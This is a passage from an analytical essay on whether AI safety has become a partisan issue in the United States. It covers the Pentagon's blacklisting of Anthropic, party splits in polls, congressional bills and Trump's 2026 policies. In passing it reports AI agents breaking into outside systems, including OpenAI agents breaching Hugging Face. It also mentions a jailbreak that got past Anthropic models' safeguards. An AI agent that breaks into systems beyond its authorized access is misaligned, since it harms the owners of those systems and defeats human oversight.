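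Military need explains the scale of the penalty less well. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor. Trump's ban also covered agencies with no weapons, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Retaliation against a company for criticizing the government is political, but a company doesn't have to be left-wing to face it.

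OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon might show whether officials objected to Anthropic's limits or to Anthropic itself. Altman announced that his agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, DW reported. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, it probably objected to Anthropic. However, Altman added that the department already "reflects them in law and policy", so OpenAI's terms may only restate existing law, whereas Amodei wanted to rule out some surveillance that is currently legal. The comparison is only suggestive without the text of both contracts.

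On this evidence, a disagreement about military control started the conflict, and political hostility probably turned a lost contract into a government-wide ban.

A simple dislike of guardrails does not easily explain the administration's next move. In June 2026, it placed export controls on two newly released Anthropic models after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Masnick (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off access to both. Officials had objected in February to restrictions that Anthropic would not remove, but in June they acted because someone had found a way past its restrictions. Newer versions of one of the models are now publicly available.

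Neither side has fully won in court. Lin's ruling remains in effect, and so does the designation that the appeals court upheld. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would.

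The judges have split only partly along party lines. Trump appointed both members of the appeals court majority, and Biden appointed Lin. But the first President Bush appointed Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented on the appeals court. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not legal grounds for a blacklisting.

### Was the label fair?

Critics of "woke AI" had real evidence. Gemini's pictures were false, and they resulted from a deliberate adjustment that Google admitted it had got wrong. This gave conservatives some reason to conclude that people working on "safety" were building their politics into products. Such suspicions are also hard to disprove when companies hide how they moderate AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) warn in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* that the public can then take prominent errors as proof of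 a secret agenda.

However, three striking examples do not show how common political slant is, and Trump's order cites no measurement of it. A company might also correct a real slant without changing its safety work on bioweapons or hacking, so evidence of slant is not an argument against that work.

Republicans also applied the label to rules that had nothing to do with political bias. Cruz used it for testing standards, and Trump used it for a company that would not help with mass surveillance. Conservatives who distrust government power might well have sided with Anthropic on surveillance, and Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress oppose the government's purchases of personal data. Calling the company "woke" gave Republicans a party cue on a question where their own values could have led them either way. A defender of Trump could answer that the word described Anthropic's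 staff and not its contract, but the administration wanted to change the contract.

Both readings can be right because they concern different things, and the first may help explain the second. Critics who had been right about Gemini were easier to believe when they said the same about testing standards, especially since few people had read those standards.

### Did the public take up the label?

Trump's attack does not seem to have made Anthropic a company that only Democrats like. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of highly visible companies, and The Washington Times (2026) reported its results by party in May 2026, less than three months after the ban. Anthropic, which was new to the poll, ranked 15th, far above OpenAI at 68th, and its scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and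 12 points higher in 2026. The scores of Nvidia, Meta and X also shifted toward Republicans.

Perhaps most Republicans never heard Trump's charge, or heard it and did not care. Or the charge may have hurt Anthropic. Other AI companies became relatively more popular with Republicans after 2024, and Anthropic might have too if Trump had not attacked it. There is no earlier score for Anthropic to check this against. People can also admire a company without wanting the rules it supports.

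The questions in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey correspond more closely to the three meanings of safety. In early March 2024, days after the Gemini episode, 1,756 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how important four goals were to them in choosing an AI service. Accuracy averaged 6.02, preventing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" 5.65, reducing bias 5.54, and promoting positive social values 4.55. The 1,800 German respondents rated every goal lower than the Americans did, and they rated safety highest.

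Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected Republicans to resist bias reduction but to be more accepting of safety measures. They published no averages by party, but their statistical model for the United States allows an estimate. The table shows the model's estimates for two hypothetical men at opposite ends of the ideological scale, both without a postgraduate degree and average in age, use of AI and support for free speech.

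| Estimated rating out of 7 | Most liberal, leans Democratic | Most conservative, does not lean Democratic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing dangerous or harmful content | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Reducing bias | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |

Support for safety holds up somewhat better among conservatives than support for bias reduction, though they still rate bias reduction at 4.9, above the midpoint of 4. Conservative views significantly lowered the rating for bias reduction but not the one for safety. However, the margins of error for the two effects overlap, so the survey does not prove that they differ.

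It provides even less evidence about Republicans as such. Once the model accounts for ideology, leaning Democratic makes no significant difference to either rating, and the people who do not lean Democratic include independents as well as Republicans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report that supporters of the Democrats and of Germany's Green Party were more supportive of all four goals, but that result combines the two countries.

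Other results also suggest that Americans were not split into two hostile camps. Women rated safety 0.69 points higher than otherwise similar men, a larger gap than between the most liberal and most conservative men in the table. Americans who strongly supported free speech rated safety and bias reduction about as highly as everyone else, although Trump and Musk had attacked guardrails in the name of free speech.

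The survey's question about safety is ambiguous in the same way as the word itself. "Harmful content" could mean an ethnic slur or instructions for making nerve gas, and a respondent who gave a low rating may have been thinking only of the slur.

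## Do voters divide by party over AI risk?

Many people in both parties worry about AI, and majorities of both want the government to regulate it more strictly. But Democrats now worry more than Republicans, and the parties differ by about 20 points on whether AI is developing too fast and on whether the government should regulate it more.

A few years ago, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) that the share of Republicans who were more concerned fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in June 2025. Among Democrats, it rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Because concern was falling among Republicans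 and rising among Democrats, there was little reason to expect the parties to stay level.

Democrats and Republicans soon diverged. In February and March 2026, 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans had a negative view of AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). YouGov (2026) found a similar gap around the start of June on whether AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap on that question in a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. A week earlier, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a 24-point gap on whether the risks of AI are very serious.

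Three other polls are from September and October. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a short survey of likely voters. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, described a Politico poll but gave no figures by party. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

| Poll and date | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
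|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly | – | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Negative view of AI | 42% | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety comes before innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% | 7 |
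| Pew, March 2025 | 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, early October 2026 | Registered voters | Support stricter regulation of AI | – | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Adults | The risks of AI are very serious | – | 53% | 29% | 24 |
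| Reuters/Ipsos, early October 2026 | Registered voters | Support limits on building data centers | 56% | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | – | – | – |

### Where the parties agree and where they part

Democrats and Republicans are closest on general aims. Large majorities of both put safety ahead of innovation. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. These aims are easy to agree with because neither question includes the possible drawbacks of safety or control.

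On speed and regulation, the gap grows to about 20 points, although most Republicans still give the same answer as most Democrats. Of the two policies in the table, only limits on data centers have majority support in one party but not the other. Voters who want those limits are often thinking of electricity bills and the effect on nearby communities, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

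Competition with China accounts for some of the disagreement. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on economic growth and on competing with countries like China. The Politico poll suggests that people can hold this priority and still fear AI. Most respondents thought AI might destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Goddard notes that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

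A Republican can take the danger as seriously as a Democrat does and still oppose slowing down, for fear that China would not do the same. This fits the explanation that the parties divide over what safety policies require rather than who proposes them. But Trump makes the same argument about China, and some of his voters may have learned it from him.

YouGov's September result is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the danger itself. Only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious, compared with 53 percent of Democrats. The parties may contain similar numbers of worried people but Democrats may worry more intensely, which Pew's question would not measure. Another possibility is solution aversion, meaning that Republicans who dislike the idea of slowing AI development have come to doubt that the risks are serious.

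### Did the gap widen in 2026?

The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who say AI is moving too fast grew from 5 points around the start of June to 22 points in late September. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September, people inside the AI industry warned publicly that the technology could be disastrous, and Trump attacked the "doomers" online. If voters follow party cues, Republicans should have become less worried after those attacks and Democrats more worried. Between the June and September polls, the share saying AI is moving too fast fell 12 points among Republicans and rose 5 points among Democrats.

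But YouGov conducted the first poll and AP-NORC the second, and pollsters recruit people differently and offer them different answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included "not sure" as an answer, which 16 percent chose. Nineteen percent said the pace was about right, compared with 27 percent in the AP-NORC poll. Differences like these could produce part of the apparent change. The evidence that the partisan gap is widening will be much better once a single pollster repeats the same question. For now, a real increase of uncertain size seems likely, since two pollsters found gaps above 20 points in September and none of the earlier questions about worry had a gap above 7.

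### How the question changes the gap

A question that names a politician divides Republicans and Democrats far more than one about AI alone. In *Trump and AI*, the same people answered both kinds of question on the same days. The parties differed by 7 points on whether safety should come before innovation, but by 36 points on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 40 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of. A news report that cited only the approval question would make AI look like an ordinary partisan issue.

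Answers to questions about trust also depend on who is in power. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Democrats who distrusted American regulation were evidently not opposed to regulation itself. CBS News also found that most Democrats doubted government policy would ensure the proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

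Answers also depend on which downside the question mentions. In September, more than half of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Politico's respondents were split when the question raised the prospect of falling behind. But mentioning China is not enough to divide people. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of both parties. Unlike Politico's question, Fox's left open the possibility that a careful country could keep its lead.

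Support is very broad when the only stated drawback is delay. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. That must include most Republicans. If Republicans were 30 percent of the sample, and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, 53 percent of Republicans would still have supported them.

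### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Democrats have no clear lead on AI safety in the four polls below. If voters saw it as a Democratic cause, the party should have one, since most people want more AI safety. The Greek Courier (2026) reported the NBC News figures, and Fox News (2026) published its own.

| Poll | Democrats better on AI | Republicans better on AI | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
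| NBC News, March 2026 | 19% | 20% | Neither 33%, about the same 24% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% in all |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% in all |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | Neither 39% |

The parties are within 5 points of each other on AI in every poll, and the leads in the Fox News and New York Times/Siena polls are within the margin of error. The question's wording mainly affects how many people pick a party. When pollsters offer "neither" as an answer, well over half of respondents decline to pick one. Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue NBC News asked about, and Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called the issue "up for grabs".

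AI was the only issue in the New York Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led, and they led only narrowly. Democrats were ahead by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit. Yet two-thirds of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. Voters may see AI as a business and technology issue, where they are used to trusting Republicans, so the narrow lead doesn't prove that they trust Republicans on AI safety. It does suggest that most people don't yet see Democrats as the party of AI safety.

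### Jobs, party and ideology

Two academic studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether politics shapes opinion on AI. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from the technology. They asked, for example, whether it would raise or lower prices and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then grouped people who gave similar patterns of answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes four groups, ranging from people who expect cheaper goods and more productive workers to people who expect companies to use AI to replace staff and harm consumers.

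People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as bans on certain systems, to policies that help workers retrain. These beliefs already lined up with party preferences, and Borwein's team concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. In a separate experiment, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, also reported an emerging partisan divide in the United States. They suggested that people's expectations about AI's effect on prices, as well as on jobs, may matter for political support for AI.

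Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found much less division. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

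Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. People on the left and the right made much the same choices. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that the left would more strongly prefer government rules to rules set by industry, but the difference was modest.

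Both results can be right, for several reasons:

- **Subject:** Borwein's team asked who gains and loses economically, which the parties have argued about for a century. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how to design rules.
- **Measure of politics:** Lundgren and Tallberg did not use party. They placed people on the left or right by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. As Barber and Pope's experiment with Trump's positions showed, partisans can follow a leader even against their own ideology.
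- **Countries:** Lundgren and Tallberg combined all seven countries when they compared left and right, and Americans were only 14 percent of the sample. If the American left and right differed by 14 points and nobody else differed at all, the combined difference would be about 2 points.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who think AI is risky have a much stronger preference for safety. The parties could therefore also split if Republicans came to see AI as less dangerous than Democrats do, even if Republicans' principles about regulation stayed the same. YouGov's September figures suggest that this may be happening.

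The study also found that the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Politicians and donors come mostly from the first group, so they may misjudge how much ordinary voters in their own party care about safety.

### Would voters reward a candidate for it?

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects votes. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents from Michigan and five Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. The institute has repeatedly warned against federal preemption of state AI laws, so it had an interest in the outcome.

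Each respondent read about one candidate in the 2026 congressional elections. Toscano and Stone randomly assigned the candidate a party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for the power plants that data centers need. Respondents said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

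Voters for both Trump and Kamala Harris favored candidates who would make companies liable. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who supported preemption or faster permits. Republicans as a whole were fairly neutral on both, but those in the 17 states where Trump did best strongly opposed Republican candidates who supported preemption. Trump had recently signed an order seeking preemption, which suggests these voters weren't simply following his lead. But the question didn't mention Trump's view, and many respondents may not have known it.

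Toscano and Stone go too far when they write that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" for politicians. They found that Republicans in strongly Democratic states preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption. They also warn readers to take what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". In a real election, the candidate's opponent would reply, and voters would have many other issues to weigh.

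The experiment is also a weak test of party cues. Toscano and Stone stress results for candidates from the voter's own party, which would not show a recoil from the other party. None of the three positions was about catastrophic risk, and protecting children from harm is among the easiest causes for both parties to support. Other questions in the survey did cover catastrophic harm. Sixty-nine percent of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70 percent wanted them for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist. Support for penalties in these cases tended to be higher in the Republican states than in the country as a whole.

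### How firm is the agreement?

Few people seem to care much about AI compared with other issues. It ranked 29th in importance in a survey by the Democratic analyst David Shor, according to a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026). The commenter also points out that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without any meaningful political action. AI may have risen in importance since that post, which was published in May, before the warnings in September. But in October, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be.

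Job losses could change that. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 60 percent who said the same of illegal immigration. If layoffs make AI a major issue, voters will judge it by their beliefs about who wins and loses, which Borwein's team found already align with party. The partisan dispute over jobs could then extend to safety rules, such as a requirement to test AI models for bioweapons risks.

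Most of these polls also describe a policy without saying who supports it, as the first Green New Deal poll did before Republican support for that plan fell. Many Republicans don't know where Trump stands on AI. In *Trump and AI*, only 42 percent thought he put innovation first, while 28 percent thought he put safety first and 30 percent were not sure. Some of those who want more safety must therefore believe that Trump agrees with them. If they learn otherwise, they could change their minds about AI or think less of Trump's policy. There are signs of the second reaction. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. And 61 percent wanted stricter regulation weeks after Trump had attacked the doomers. Trump's position could still have more effect in a presidential campaign, when people who have missed or ignored it so far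 would hear it constantly.

An experiment that varied who endorses a safety rule could measure this. A related trial registered in August 2026, Siyu Wang's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), tests the effect of identity instead. Wang planned to have 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, and then divide $100 among organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. Participants would also rate policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The results could show whether people judge AI differently when they think of themselves as, say, workers or members of a cultural group, but not what happens when a party leader takes a side. With so few participants, the trial can reliably detect only fairly large differences between the two identity groups' responses.

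## Do elected officials divide by party over AI safety?

Members of Congress are further apart on AI than voters are. In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted 256 senators and representatives into three groups by their attitude toward AI. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of each party held the other party's typical view. The share of Republicans who were positive was therefore more than 50 points higher than the share of Democrats, while recent polls of voters have found partisan gaps of about 20 points on how fast AI is developing and whether it needs stricter rules.

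### How NOTUS sorted Congress

Mathur labeled members based on public statements and proposed bills. Mathur usually labeled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI, and positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. Those in between counted as mixed. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels as a result.

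Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective", and the results shifted after lawmakers' offices responded. The first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff objected that the label was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians ignored AI's challenges, but his reply to Mathur also praised AI's innovations. Without these changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been about nine points higher, close to the positive share of Republicans. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to a more positive label.

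The database also omits more than half of Congress, because Mathur could not find enough material on those members. Members who have said little about AI are probably less divided over it than those who have sponsored bills, so the gap between the parties may be smaller in Congress as a whole.

Politicians' general attitudes to AI also don't show their positions on catastrophic risk. Mathur's examples of critical statements include a warning from Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, that AI without new rules would let the government override Americans' privacy rights. The positive examples include an article by Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, supporting faster permits for AI infrastructure. Neither concerns bioweapons or loss of human control. A member of Congress could agree with Lee about permits and still want the government to test frontier models.

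Republicans who answered Mathur mostly gave policy reasons for their views. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue", and Tom McClintock of California wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better", though none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, put more weight on Trump, whose hands-off approach he said "really set things back in Congress". Politicians may misjudge what shapes their views, as did the students in Cohen's welfare experiment, who credited the details of the plan when the party label had swayed them.

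### Local officials before the Biden AI order

Support for regulating AI grew among local Republican officials between 2022 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

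The second survey ended about four months before Biden signed his AI order. Local Republicans were therefore becoming more favorable to regulation shortly before their party's leaders promised to repeal the order. This fits the view that the order reduced Republican support for regulation, but there is no later survey of whether local officials then changed their minds, and they may take their cues from different people than members of Congress do.

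Hatz and colleagues also found that officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about policy, which supports the rival explanation that the parties divide over remedies. Democrats were more likely to support rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", but the question combined safety with fairness, so the result doesn't show which one Republicans disliked.

### Bills and votes that crossed party lines

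In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI. Its 253-page report contained 85 recommendations, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored them. The members reached agreement even though the Republican Party promised to repeal the Biden AI order while they were working. But the recommendations were not binding, so no company had to change anything.

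In the most lopsided vote, in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill. House Republicans had put the ban in the bill, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment to remove it. The vote is stronger evidence of opposition to preemption than of support for safety rules, because the ban would have covered state laws on many subjects, including faked images and children's use of chatbots. Even Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

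Cruz and others soon tried again. In December 2025, Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, gave up trying to put preemption in the annual defense bill, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

Two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, then tried to trade preemption for safety rules. On 4 June 2026, they released a draft called the Great American AI Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes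 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that also thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill focused on the most advanced models. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The bill would set the same rules in every state, requiring the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

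| Proposal | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | House Republicans, Cruz | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Preemption in the defense bill, late 2025 | White House, Scalise, Cruz | Scalise gave up |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Remained a draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | No House vote by mid-September |

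Bipartisan sponsorship has not produced a law on frontier models. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

In June, the House Science Committee advanced one of the less prominent bills, Obernolte's proposal to write the testing office CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If it becomes law, only Congress could abolish the office, which could matter if power changes hands.

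### Divisions inside each party

Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls federal preemption of state AI laws the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology. Republican states have passed their own rules, which their governors defend against the White House and many of their representatives are reluctant to override. Governor Ron DeSantis opposed preemption and asked Florida's legislature for state AI rules in December 2025. Florida has since gone further than most Democratic states. In September 2026, it tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

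A states' rights argument gives conservatives a way to support AI rules without agreeing with Democrats about regulation in general. The argument is less useful for passing a federal testing law, because a Republican who wants Tennessee to write its own rules may oppose any federal ones.

Others on the right object to AI itself. Senator Josh Hawley is the best known of them in Congress. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) argued that a political response was increasingly urgent. By contrast, Representative Brian Babin of Texas wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race with China depends on "smart policy, not government control." But Republicans in Congress are tougher on companies when the subject is China. After a scandal in November 2026 over suspected Chinese spying on the chipmaker Nvidia, members of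 both parties pushed for stricter export controls. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chair, released records showing that Trump's Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Democrats disagree about how critical of AI to be and which problem to tackle first. Some told Mathur that they wanted to embrace the public backlash, but a dozen offices did not want their members included among AI's critics. Mathur found that some also worry about falling behind China. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has sponsored a moratorium on data centers, while Trahan has concentrated on audits and incident reports. Members who care most about privacy or civil rights may want those protections in the same law. Biometric Update's *AI regulation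 set to become US midterm battleground* judged that Democrats would be unlikely to accept broad preemption without such protections. Winning Democratic votes could therefore require the same kind of bundling that made the Biden AI order easier to attack.

### Trump's policy from late 2025

After Congress twice refused to act against state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws. The order threatened the choices of voters in Democratic and Republican states alike, "from California to South Dakota", as Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* put it.

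Six months later, Trump signed his voluntary testing order, but he had not changed his mind about regulation. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". He told reporters that "negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

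On 19 September, Trump blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for growing concern about data centers and AI risk, which gave Republican voters a strong cue not to worry about AI risk. But ten days later, he signed the White House accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire outside auditors and let an independent committee review the findings. People worried about AI risk had asked for several of these measures.

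In October, he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of Clayton's deputies on the task force, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

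Amodei thought voluntary measures were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but the law would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

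Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who still advises Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. He had made the same charge against Anthropic a year earlier. The charge has some basis, because a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up. But Musk, a major Trump donor, had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as had Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These men compete with one another, so Anthropic's interests alone can't explain why they agreed.

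### Have Republicans dropped their opposition?

Trump's record contradicts the simplest form of the fear that Republicans would lastingly oppose AI safety because Democrats had adopted it first. His administration kept the government's testing office and asked for early access to models, and the accord includes outside auditors, which the Biden AI order did not require.

Nearly all of it depends on the companies' consent, though. Republicans blocked two bills in the Senate that would have made safety measures compulsory, and it is not yet clear from Obernolte's bill how many Republicans would vote for a binding rule. The administration acted after the debut of Mythos and a series of break-ins by AI agents. These events may have forced it to act without making Republicans more sympathetic to the people who had predicted them.

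Some Republicans still hold the early entrants' connections against them. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that Republicans consider hostile to the industry, but Coxon denied it. Romoser and colleagues, however, say Republicans object to these groups because of their focus on existential risk and support for government controls. If so, a group with no Democratic ties might have met the same reception.

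Republican leaders seem to accept safety measures as long as the president controls them and companies can decline. These measures may not outlast the events that prompted them, because a president who is no longer worried could stop asking for them.

### Have Democrats moved in response?

Democrats have become more vocal since September. In one week, Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up California's independent oversight of AI companies and Josh Shapiro gave a speech on what Pennsylvania was doing, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026). Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told a rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and seek an international treaty on AI. By the end of October, Democrats were making voters' anxiety about AI a theme for the 2028 presidential race, according to *Democrats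 see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026).

Democrats may have been reacting against Trump, but Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and news of AI agents breaking into outside systems came in the same few weeks, and any of these could have had the same effect. When Trump adopted voluntary testing and auditing, leading Democrats asked for stricter versions rather than opposing them, which suggests they were not simply reacting against him.

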